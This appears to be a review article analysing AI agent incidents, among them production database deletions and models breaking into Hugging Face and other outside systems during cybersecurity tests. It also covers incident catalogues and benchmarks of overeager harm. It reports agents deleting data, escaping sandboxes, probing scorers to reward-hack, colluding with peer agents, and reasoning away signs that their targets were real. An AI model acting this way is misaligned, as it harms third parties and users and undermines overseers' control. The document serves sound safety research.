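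When asked why it chose a command, a language model writes new text based on the conversation so far. The conversation may include useful earlier reasoning and commands, but the model has no separate record of its motives to consult. If its earlier text doesn't explain the choice, the model will usually supply a plausible reason anyway. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that even the reasoning a model writes before acting doesn't always match the process that produced the action. An explanation written afterwards for an angry owner may also be skewed towards a full apology, because that is the agreeable answer and, as Ezell and colleagues note, user feedback can train models to be agreeable at the expense of being correct.

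An agent that confesses to breaking a rule may have considered the rule and ignored it, or the rule may have played no part in its choice. If it would write much the same confession nine times out of ten in either case, the confession gives no reason to favour one explanation over the other.

The PocketOS agent also confessed to breaking a rule that, read literally, did not cover what it did. The rule prohibits destructive commands in git, the program that keeps the history of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule mentions. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the agent offered it only after the deletion. A separate rule against guessing does seem to apply, if the agent really was guessing.

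Replit's agent claimed that a rollback would not work, but it did. The agent also said that it had deleted the data because it panicked in response to empty queries. Lemkin had no similar way to check that explanation, and an agent that had just been wrong about a database is an unreliable source on its own state. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the database as well. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* gave a similar warning about the PocketOS details that came from the chatbot.

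An agent's explanation can still help an investigator decide where to look. An investigator can check the claim on Cursor's forum about misplaced quotation marks by reading the command, but has no similar way to check an explanation like "carelessness" or "panic".

### Following the causes back

Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from the study of accidents in fields such as aviation, where investigators examine supervision, equipment and company practice as well as the pilot's mistake. They sort the causes of an agent's accident into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, through its training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, and cover the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are visible faults in the agent's behavior at one of four stages: observing,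 understanding, deciding and carrying out an action. The term doesn't assume a human-like mind. These errors are the most immediate cause of the damage, but system and contextual factors lead to them.

Applied to PocketOS, the method gives the following chain.

| Link | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System: training | Unknown | Would need Anthropic's records |
| System: instructions | Rules against guessing and destructive git commands | Crane; the agent's quotation |
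| System: harness | Cursor let the command through | Railway received it |
| Context: task | A credential problem in staging, with no request to delete anything | Crane |
| Context: tools | A token for the whole account, and a route that deleted at once | Crane and Abdelwahab |
| Context: information | No clear sign of how much the token allowed | Crane; Abdelwahab partly agrees |
| Cognitive: observation | The agent didn't check whether production used the volume | The agent's text; a session log could confirm it |
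| Cognitive: understanding | The agent took the volume to be staging only | The agent's text alone |
| Cognitive: decision | The agent deleted the volume instead of asking | The command, with Crane's account of the task |
| Cognitive: execution | No error, since the command did what it was meant to do | Abdelwahab |

The middle of the causal chain is the best documented, since two companies describe the same token and the same missing delay. The evidence is poor on how the model's training contributed and on what the agent thought the volume was. Anyone who relies only on the well-documented causes will therefore focus mostly on tokens and backups, even if the model's training mattered just as much.

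The harness is a partial exception, because Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Crane takes the deletion as proof that these guardrails failed, but they might also have been switched off, or not have recognised a web request to Railway as destructive. Checking Cursor's logs and settings would establish which of these happened. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway had restored the data.

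Distinguishing a misunderstanding from a bad decision matters most for deciding what to fix. If the agent had good grounds to think the volume held only test data, clearer labels would have helped. If it had no idea what the volume held and deleted it anyway, its mistake was acting without checking, and it might not have read better labels. Ezell and colleagues had the same difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that let a malicious email extract private data. They couldn't tell from public information whether the assistant failed to recognise that the email's commands came from an outsider, or recognised this and obeyed anyway.

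They recommend that companies keep complete logs of an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions for a set period, and for longer after an accident. When they wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing, which may make it impossible to fully investigate their accidents.

The other accidents each fall under a different one of these headings. If the reports are right, the script that followed the junctions was a failure of understanding, and the badly quoted command was a failure of execution. At DataTalks.Club, the agent had wrong information about which system was real, which is a contextual factor. All three accidents ended in mass deletion, but a fix for one would do little to prevent the others.

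### What collections of incidents can show

Several organisations collect such cases. METR, a research group that tests AI models, maintains *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly went against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests. Staff picked these as the most interesting examples from a larger pool, which included more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously.

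Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which report tests of a model at release, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may just publish more detail, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. The selection also leaves out the Replit and PocketOS incidents, and the deletion of the 48,000 files probably wouldn't qualify, since nothing suggests that the agent knew what it was deleting.

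METR reports that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, cover a wider range of incidents but rely on news articles. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry combines three reports into one incident, uses the word "reportedly" and records that Railway helped to recover the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* files the company under real estate, though its customers mostly rent out cars. The entry's AI-written summary lists "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. Anyone who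 adds up losses from such entries will therefore count some data that the owners got back.

None of these collections can give the chance that a run ends in damage. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{runs} \times \text{chance of harm per run} \times \text{chance that someone reports it}$$

Suppose there are 100 million runs and 100 reports of harm. Those reports would fit a harm rate of one in 100,000 runs if one case in ten is reported. They would also fit a rate a hundred times higher, one in 1,000 runs, if only one case in 1,000 is reported.

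Trends are just as hard to infer. Chandler cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. He treats the count as a sign that such behaviour is increasing. The number of cases may well have grown, but if reports double while use quadruples, and people are as likely to report as before, the risk per run has halved. Publicity can also increase the number of reports, because a famous accident encourages others to come forward.

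The collections are better at showing what can happen than how often it happens. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that an agent with ordinary access can delete a production database during a routine job, and several cases show the same weakness in products from different companies. Estimating a rate also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong. The companies that operate agents can do that best, using their logs, while outside researchers can do it only on tasks they set themselves.

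## Intrusions into outside systems during cybersecurity tests

Developers keep full records of their own tests, so investigators can examine an accident in a test more closely than one at a customer's company. In 2026, several accidents during cybersecurity exercises harmed people and companies that had no part in them. In such an exercise, a developer asks a model to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag, to learn how much damage the model could do if somebody misused it. Breaking into the practice system was the task, so only the harm to outsiders counts as a side effect.

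### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

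The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, in an environment without direct internet access. They found flaws in that environment and escaped. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, took part. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products (OpenAI, 2026). Its monitoring of models' written reasoning also didn't cover this test. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these exercises.

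*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt, so outsiders can't check how clearly it set limits. The agents' written reasoning shows that at least some of them knew they had gone beyond the task. One wrote that its instructions were to attack the exercise's target, "not external HF", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

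Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and out of scope, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

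The agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a pass on exercises they couldn't solve honestly. There were 198 exercises that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect of attempted reward hacking. The attack gained the agents nothing, because the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

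The agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company, so a false belief about the target explains little of what they did. Such a belief could explain much more in Anthropic's incidents, where two of the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation.

### The four Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet, and identifies three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

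| Model | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied a real company's user records; one run also deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding (most aggressive run) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems; entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
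| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a third party's system and read one person's private information | The model used up its budget |

Irregular, an outside firm, built all four exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. The models kept their ordinary safety training but ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

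Mythos 5 could have harmed many more people, because it put its code on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The registry removed the code within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them. The early version of Opus 4.6 is the most sympathetic case, because it had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the exercise going.

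The July search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. The chance that a model will attack an outside system it encounters could be higher, because many of the other runs may never have encountered one.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information about their environment, and practice systems often contain realistic details, so the models could arguably have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise. In addition, the newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped when it identified its target as real.

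Some facts in the July report already didn't fit this account well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It took the date, 2026, as one sign that the environment was staged.

The September assessment instead found two forms of misalignment. Recklessness is pursuing a task through actions that the agent has reason to think could do harm. Biased reasoning is reading evidence selectively so that it permits the action the agent is already inclined to take. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. The new experiments tested those statements against Claude's behaviour. Relying on an agent's confession after an accident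 is a similar mistake, although Claude made these statements before and during the harmful actions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead presents the assessment as evidence of a problem with how companies obtain tests from outside suppliers. One supplier's faulty exercises explain how all four models reached outside systems, but not why the models attacked them or why the models responded so differently to signs that the targets were real.

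### The same evidence in and out of context

To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic took each output that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was using and showed it, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems, but in its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet after only three of its actions, or about 1 per cent. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation after 72 per cent of its actions and ignored the question after the rest.

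The comparison is a little unfair to the original run, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, while the first model was busy with its task and had been told that it had no internet access. That statement was a good reason to doubt one realistic output, but a weaker reason to doubt hundreds. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each realistic output was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent outputs would then make the real internet the more likely explanation. These outputs weren't independent, because a good enough replica would make all of them look real. But to explain them that way, the model would have had to believe that somebody had copied much of the internet for one exercise.

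Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and to near zero by around action 1,400, when the model published the code. Nothing the model had found in the meantime justified its growing confidence that its actions would not affect real systems.

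Its answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the question was presented as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 per cent. In one exchange, it gave a 5 per cent chance that the target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 2 per cent or less.

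### Rerunning the model with edited evidence

In a resampling experiment, researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, and have the model continue from there many times. A second model grades whether each continuation includes the harmful action. If the action depends on what the model believes about its target, changing the evidence about the target should change how often the model takes that action.

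Signs that the systems were real mostly didn't change what Mythos 5 did. In reruns, Anthropic added such signs just before the model committed to publishing the code. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time. Adding signs of a simulation made no clear difference to its actions either.

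This is better evidence of recklessness than of biased reasoning. A model that writes "might be real" may still think a simulation is more likely, but even a small chance of attacking strangers should have made it stop and check. The result also suggests that biased reading of the evidence wasn't the main cause of the attack, since correcting much of the bias barely changed the behaviour.

The model's belief about whether the target was real did affect its behaviour when Anthropic left no room for doubt. After Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the code by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The two faults therefore seem to work together. The model was willing to act as long as it thought the target might be fake, and its biased reading of the evidence let it keep thinking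 so.

Reminders about scope lost much of their effect within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. The method may exaggerate this tendency, because each rerun begins with a long record of the model pursuing the attack.

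The model's internal activity adds little evidence. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in ordinary language. Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19 per cent) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own. Some descriptions also mentioned "building a justification", but this may just be an accurate summary of the argument the model was writing. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

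### Different models responded to different cues

When Anthropic paused Opus 4.7's run and questioned the model, it said in 89 per cent of answers that the company it had targeted was real, and in 75 per cent that it had permission to access the system. It had assumed this permission because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model always admitted that nobody had.

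Reruns support this explanation. Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system in about 69 per cent of unedited reruns, and in 67 per cent when a registration record showed the business was years old. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read information. A stronger prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had therefore misjudged its scope, and clear information about scope corrected the mistake. It was still reckless not to check, since it almost never questioned whether it had permission unless something prompted it to.

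The internal research model investigated at great length whether its internet access was real, but reached the wrong conclusion. It classed 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model classed 66 per cent of the same evidence that way. The original model later recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, this had been one of Anthropic's main reasons for optimism.

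Reruns made the model's decision to stop look much less reassuring. When restarted from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, half of the runs would stop within about 120 actions. If the chance instead varied between runs, some might never stop. The evidence still had some effect, because replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to zero.

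Letting the model end a broken exercise without penalty worked better. After Anthropic changed the instructions to allow this, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down. The early Opus 4.6, which kept trying to quit, might also have done no harm if its exit command had worked. Although this doesn't excuse attacking strangers' systems, it suggests that the models weren't seeking intrusion for its own sake.

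### Simulated replications

A few incidents can't show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built a simulation of them with a fake internet and an exercise whose only solution lay outside its stated scope. An AI model acting as an automated auditor ran the simulation. Mythos 5 caused severe harm, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

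Anthropic advises caution about these rates because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. A model that harms only what it correctly identifies as fake is less worrying, but models can be wrong about this, as the original incidents show.

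The replication doesn't show steady progress either. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 caused severe harm in 21 and 22 per cent of runs, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 is the clear outlier. Anthropic scanned training data and found milder biased reasoning but no single cause. The company now thinks it was a mistake to leave out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure.

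A separate simulation set ordinary software and data tasks that the model couldn't complete without testing or breaking the limits of its environment. The newer models did better. Mythos 5 tried to cross the limits in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70 per cent. These results cast some doubt on Anthropic's view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. However, most ordinary tasks can be completed within the environment's limits, and released products have extra safeguards, including a reviewer of agent actions that would have stopped two of the three main incidents.

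### Independent investigations

By September, Anthropic had agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two other METR reports on Anthropic address different questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on a risk report from August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The revised diagnosis of the four incidents therefore depends on Anthropic's own analysis. It is somewhat more credible than the first diagnosis because it is harsher on the company's models. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

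The best outside evidence comes from a different incident with the same model. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) called the incident serious but said it caused no real-world harm.

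Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran their own simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated, which supports Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain those attacks. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

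## How often agents do harm on harmless tasks

Researchers can measure how often agents do harm by setting the tasks themselves and counting every run. The rates they have found range from almost zero to 72 per cent, depending largely on how they chose the tasks and what they counted as harm.

### Measuring a harm that nobody asked for

An ordinary coding test checks only whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that also deletes an unrelated file can still get full marks. To detect such damage, researchers give the agent a harmless task, put something worth protecting within its reach, and check separately for completion and damage. If they checked only for damage, an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

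The damage is harder to check because the request doesn't mention it, so the researcher has to guess what the agent might damage. A check on one file misses damage to every other file. A check that flags every change misses less, but it also flags changes the user would have welcomed. Some researchers ask another language model to read the record of the run and decide whether the agent did damage, but the result can depend on which model they use.

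### Tasks on which an agent had already done harm

Chen and colleagues built VeriHarm-Bench, published in November 2026, from 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks that already had tests for a correct result. For each task, a language model reworded the request slightly, leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for one harm that might follow. One of four weaker agents then tried the new version. If the agent completed the task and did the harm, they kept the version. Otherwise the model revised it, making up to five attempts in all. This produced 1,046 candidates, from which they chose the 150 that two judge models scored highest for realism and the soundness of the harm test.

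The example of the emptied source file shows how small the changes to a request can be. The original task required a script that works when run more than once, and the new version added only that a second run should not append duplicate content. A script could do this safely by checking whether the lines were already there. The run counted as a harmful success because it passed the task test, with the right content in the merged file, but the harm test showed that the source file was empty.

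Chen and colleagues then tested four stronger agents that had not been used to build the benchmark. On average, these agents completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks. They completed 58.2 per cent while doing the specified harm and only 37.0 per cent safely. Claude Opus 4.8 most often did the harm while completing a task (72.0 per cent), followed by Claude Opus 5 (56.2), GPT-5.5-Pro (53.7) and GPT-5.6 Sol (50.7).

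The 58.2 per cent rate comes from tasks on which a weaker agent had already done the same harm. At an earlier, less selective stage, using the first rewording of each task before any revision, 16.1 or 21.1 per cent of runs ended in harmful success, depending on which model did the rewording. These runs aren't a neutral sample either, because the rewording model was already trying to elicit harm.

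Reviewers checked 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 21 valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was outside what the user wanted, and the test detected it correctly. If the same share of all 150 is valid, about 24 tasks are not. The rate of harm on the valid tasks would then be about 50 per cent if every run on an invalid task had counted as harmful, and 69 per cent if none had. The reviewers agreed only moderately, which suggests that people also find it hard to tell what a short request covers.

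The rate is also a poor measure of severity. The text from the emptied file survives in the merged one, so the user lost little more than a separate copy. In another task, the user wanted "no access issues for teammates", and the agent let every account on the machine change the files. Both count the same as destroying irreplaceable data. But each task tests for only one harm, so an agent could pass after damaging something else.

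### Scope stated and unstated

Overeager-Bench, which Qu and colleagues published in May 2026, measures overeager actions whether or not the agent finishes its task. Each of its 500 scenarios contains traps, such as the passwords file in the request to tidy a folder. Qu and colleagues recorded the agent's commands and compared the files before and after each run. A run counts as overeager if the agent triggers at least one trap. They also tested each scenario with scripted agents to confirm that a cautious agent triggers fewer traps than an overeager one. They carried out about 7,500 runs on 15 combinations of model and harness, with the permission gate disabled.

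In a smaller experiment, they took 76 hand-picked scenarios and wrote two versions of each prompt, identical except for a passage stating what the user consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code with GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The agent overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios with the passage and in 13 (17.1 per cent) without it. If the passage made no difference, each scenario whose result changed would have been equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of all 13 changing the same way would be

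$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{13} \approx 0.00024$$

The rise from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent occurred in Anthropic's harness but with a non-Anthropic model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same harness, the rate rose from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent. The experiment shows that when a test's prompt spells out the limits, the test measures how well an agent obeys stated limits but gives little evidence of how well it works out unstated ones.

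The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, where the wording, the files and other features also varied. For Claude Code with GLM-4.6, the rate was only 2.6 points higher when the prompt left the scope unstated than when it stated it, a gap that could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to dilution by the other variations. But adding variation reduces an average effect only if the statement matters more in some scenarios than in others, so the 76 scenarios in the small set were probably unusually sensitive to it. Results on the small set also varied a lot between repetitions. With a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without the passage was 6.6 per cent in one repetition and 21.1 per cent in another.

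Differences between harnesses were larger. Across three models, OpenHands, which asks permission before continuing, had overeager rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. The more permissive harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 27.7 per cent in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands. OpenHands completed 74.8 per cent of tasks, slightly more than any of the others, so its low rates didn't come from doing less work.

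A higher overeager rate doesn't always mean worse damage. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about twice as often as GLM-4.6, which had a rate of 12.8 per cent. But Sonnet 4.6 triggered only 14 of the traps that Qu and colleagues rate as critical, compared with 39 for GLM-4.6. Anyone worried mainly about losing a database might reasonably prefer Sonnet 4.6.

The rates from automatic scoring seem slightly too high. In a sample of 50 runs, the scoring flagged 25 as overeager, and human reviewers agreed on 19 of them. Qu and colleagues trace the false alarms to one type of scenario, in which an empty record of the final files could trigger a rule. That type makes up 15 of the 500 scenarios, so correcting it would lower a rate by at most three percentage points.

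### Searching for scenarios that trigger harm

In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for benign tasks that make agents overstep. In one example, the user asks an agent to move an old database to a new layout and reuse the existing configuration. A file in the folder contains live passwords. The agents copied the actual password into the migration script, whereas a careful agent would have referred to it by the name of the setting that holds it. The script works, but anyone who receives it also gets access to the live database.

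SNARE combines 24 types of overeager action with five ways of expressing permission, from explicit consent to explicit refusal, giving 120 combinations. It uses Thompson sampling, a method that directs more runs to the combinations most likely to trigger the behaviour. After *s* overeager runs out of *n*, the program represents the plausible rates for a combination by the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+n-s)$$

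It draws a random value from each distribution and runs the combinations with the highest draws. Combinations that often trigger the behaviour therefore get more runs, but those with few runs can still be chosen because their rates are uncertain. Each type of action gets at least 15 of the 500 runs for every pair of model and harness.

Across 20 such pairs, agents were overeager in 1,951 of 10,000 runs. Qu and colleagues call this an elicitation rate and warn that it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is. Besides choosing productive combinations, SNARE adds pressure to the tasks, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes" or a claim that the request comes from the company's chief technology officer. It can also add "Feel free to clean up anything else". A user who writes that has arguably widened the task's scope, so some of the deletions that follow may not be overeager.

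The adaptive search probably did little to raise the figure. Agents sprang traps at a roughly constant rate as the search went on, because the minimum number of runs for each type used up 360 of every 500. The scoring rule is a more likely cause. SNARE counts a run as overeager if the agent springs a trap or if it adds or removes any file without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change.

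That extra rule may explain why the ranking of harnesses changed. OpenHands, the safest harness in Overeager-Bench, had the highest rates in SNARE, from 22.6 to 57.2 per cent. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1 per cent in Overeager-Bench to 42.8 per cent in SNARE, while Claude Code's rate with the same model fell from 27.7 to 19.6 per cent. A harness that often leaves extra working files behind would score badly under SNARE's rule even if it were no more dangerous. Five scenarios triggered a positive result in all 19 pairs that tried them, and two of these scenarios explicitly gave permission. It seems more likely that the rule was catching ordinary file changes there than that every agent made the same serious mistake.

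Both studies find that the choice of harness matters more than the choice of model, and in SNARE it accounts for 56 per cent of the explained variation. But the safest harness differs between the two studies, so neither ranking is a good reason to choose a product.

### Developers' own tests

Developers also test for destructive actions before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a test in which an agent is partway through a job that is hard to finish without side effects, is under time pressure and can't ask a person for guidance. Another model simulates the results of the agent's commands, so no real system is at risk. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3 per cent of these simulations. It was ineffective in another 0.5 per cent, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe way to finish. Anthropic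 describes this as a significant improvement over all previous models.

A second test used real internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had deleted files, stopped running jobs or forced changes to a codebase's history without explicit permission. Anthropic cut each session off just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 continue. Mythos Preview was less destructive, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which sessions Anthropic used. Both models took a destructive action in fewer than half of the continuations, even though every starting point had already led to one. This suggests that such actions depend partly on chance, so a user who sees an agent handle a risky situation well once shouldn't assume it always will.

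Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview was reckless with tools less often than its predecessors but caused more incidents. The company attributes the incidents mainly to wider use of the model, and partly to worse behaviour in early versions.

Later cards don't show a steady improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, rates Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment overall and roughly level with Opus 4.8. It says that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. For the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. These are broad judgments, so they don't show whether the 0.3 per cent figure has risen or fallen.

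Comparing models on the same tasks gives better evidence of a trend. On VeriHarm-Bench, harmful success fell from 72.0 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 56.2 per cent for Opus 5, more than chance would easily explain. The difference between GPT-5.5-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol was three percentage points, well within the margin of error. Simulated replications of the cybersecurity incidents also showed no steady improvement from one Claude model to the next. Newer models often do less harm, but users can't assume that an upgrade reduces the risk.

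### Why the figures differ so much

The measured rate of harm probably depends most on how researchers choose the tasks. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested this by changing an agent's surroundings while keeping its task the same. They used 618 tasks in nine simulated apps, including email and payments, and averaged the results over 16 models. With nothing added, agents caused an irreversible effect outside the task's scope in 1.5 per cent of runs. When a text the agent would read called for a change in an app the task didn't need, the rate rose about 17-fold, to 25.2 per cent.

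| Test | Result | What the figure is a rate of |
|---|---|---|
| VeriHarm-Bench | 58.2% | Runs that completed the task and did one specified harm, on tasks where a weaker agent had done the same |
| Overeager-Bench | 0.2–27.7% | Runs that sprang at least one trap, for different pairs of model and harness |
| SNARE | 19.51% | Runs that sprang a trap or changed which files existed without a request, often under added pressure |
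| Mythos Preview's simulated job | 0.3% | Runs with a destructive action, on a job that was hard to finish without side effects |
| Lia and Dipta, nothing added | 1.5% | Runs with an irreversible effect outside the scope, averaged over 16 models |

None of these figures measures how often agents do harm in ordinary use. Even the 1.5 per cent figure comes from a simulation and includes results from much weaker models than most people would now choose.

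Anthropic's simulated job also tempts the agent to do damage, yet agents did harm far less often there than on VeriHarm-Bench, so the choice of tasks can't explain the whole difference. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent had failed. The kind of harm also differs. A model that has learned not to shut down a live service may still write a script that empties a text file, because that looks like a normal part of the job.

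The denominator can also change which model looks safer. GPT-5.5-Pro completed the task but did harm along the way in 53.7 per cent of all VeriHarm-Bench tasks, slightly less than Opus 5. But it completed fewer tasks, and it did harm in 60.2 per cent of those, compared with 57.7 per cent for Opus 5. Lia and Dipta found a related problem with runs in which the agent never read the tempting text. With all four of their hazards combined, agents tried to change an app outside the task in 18.0 per cent of all runs, but in 23.9 per cent of runs in which they had read the text. More capable agents tended to come across more of these texts, so an agent can look safe partly because it misses them.

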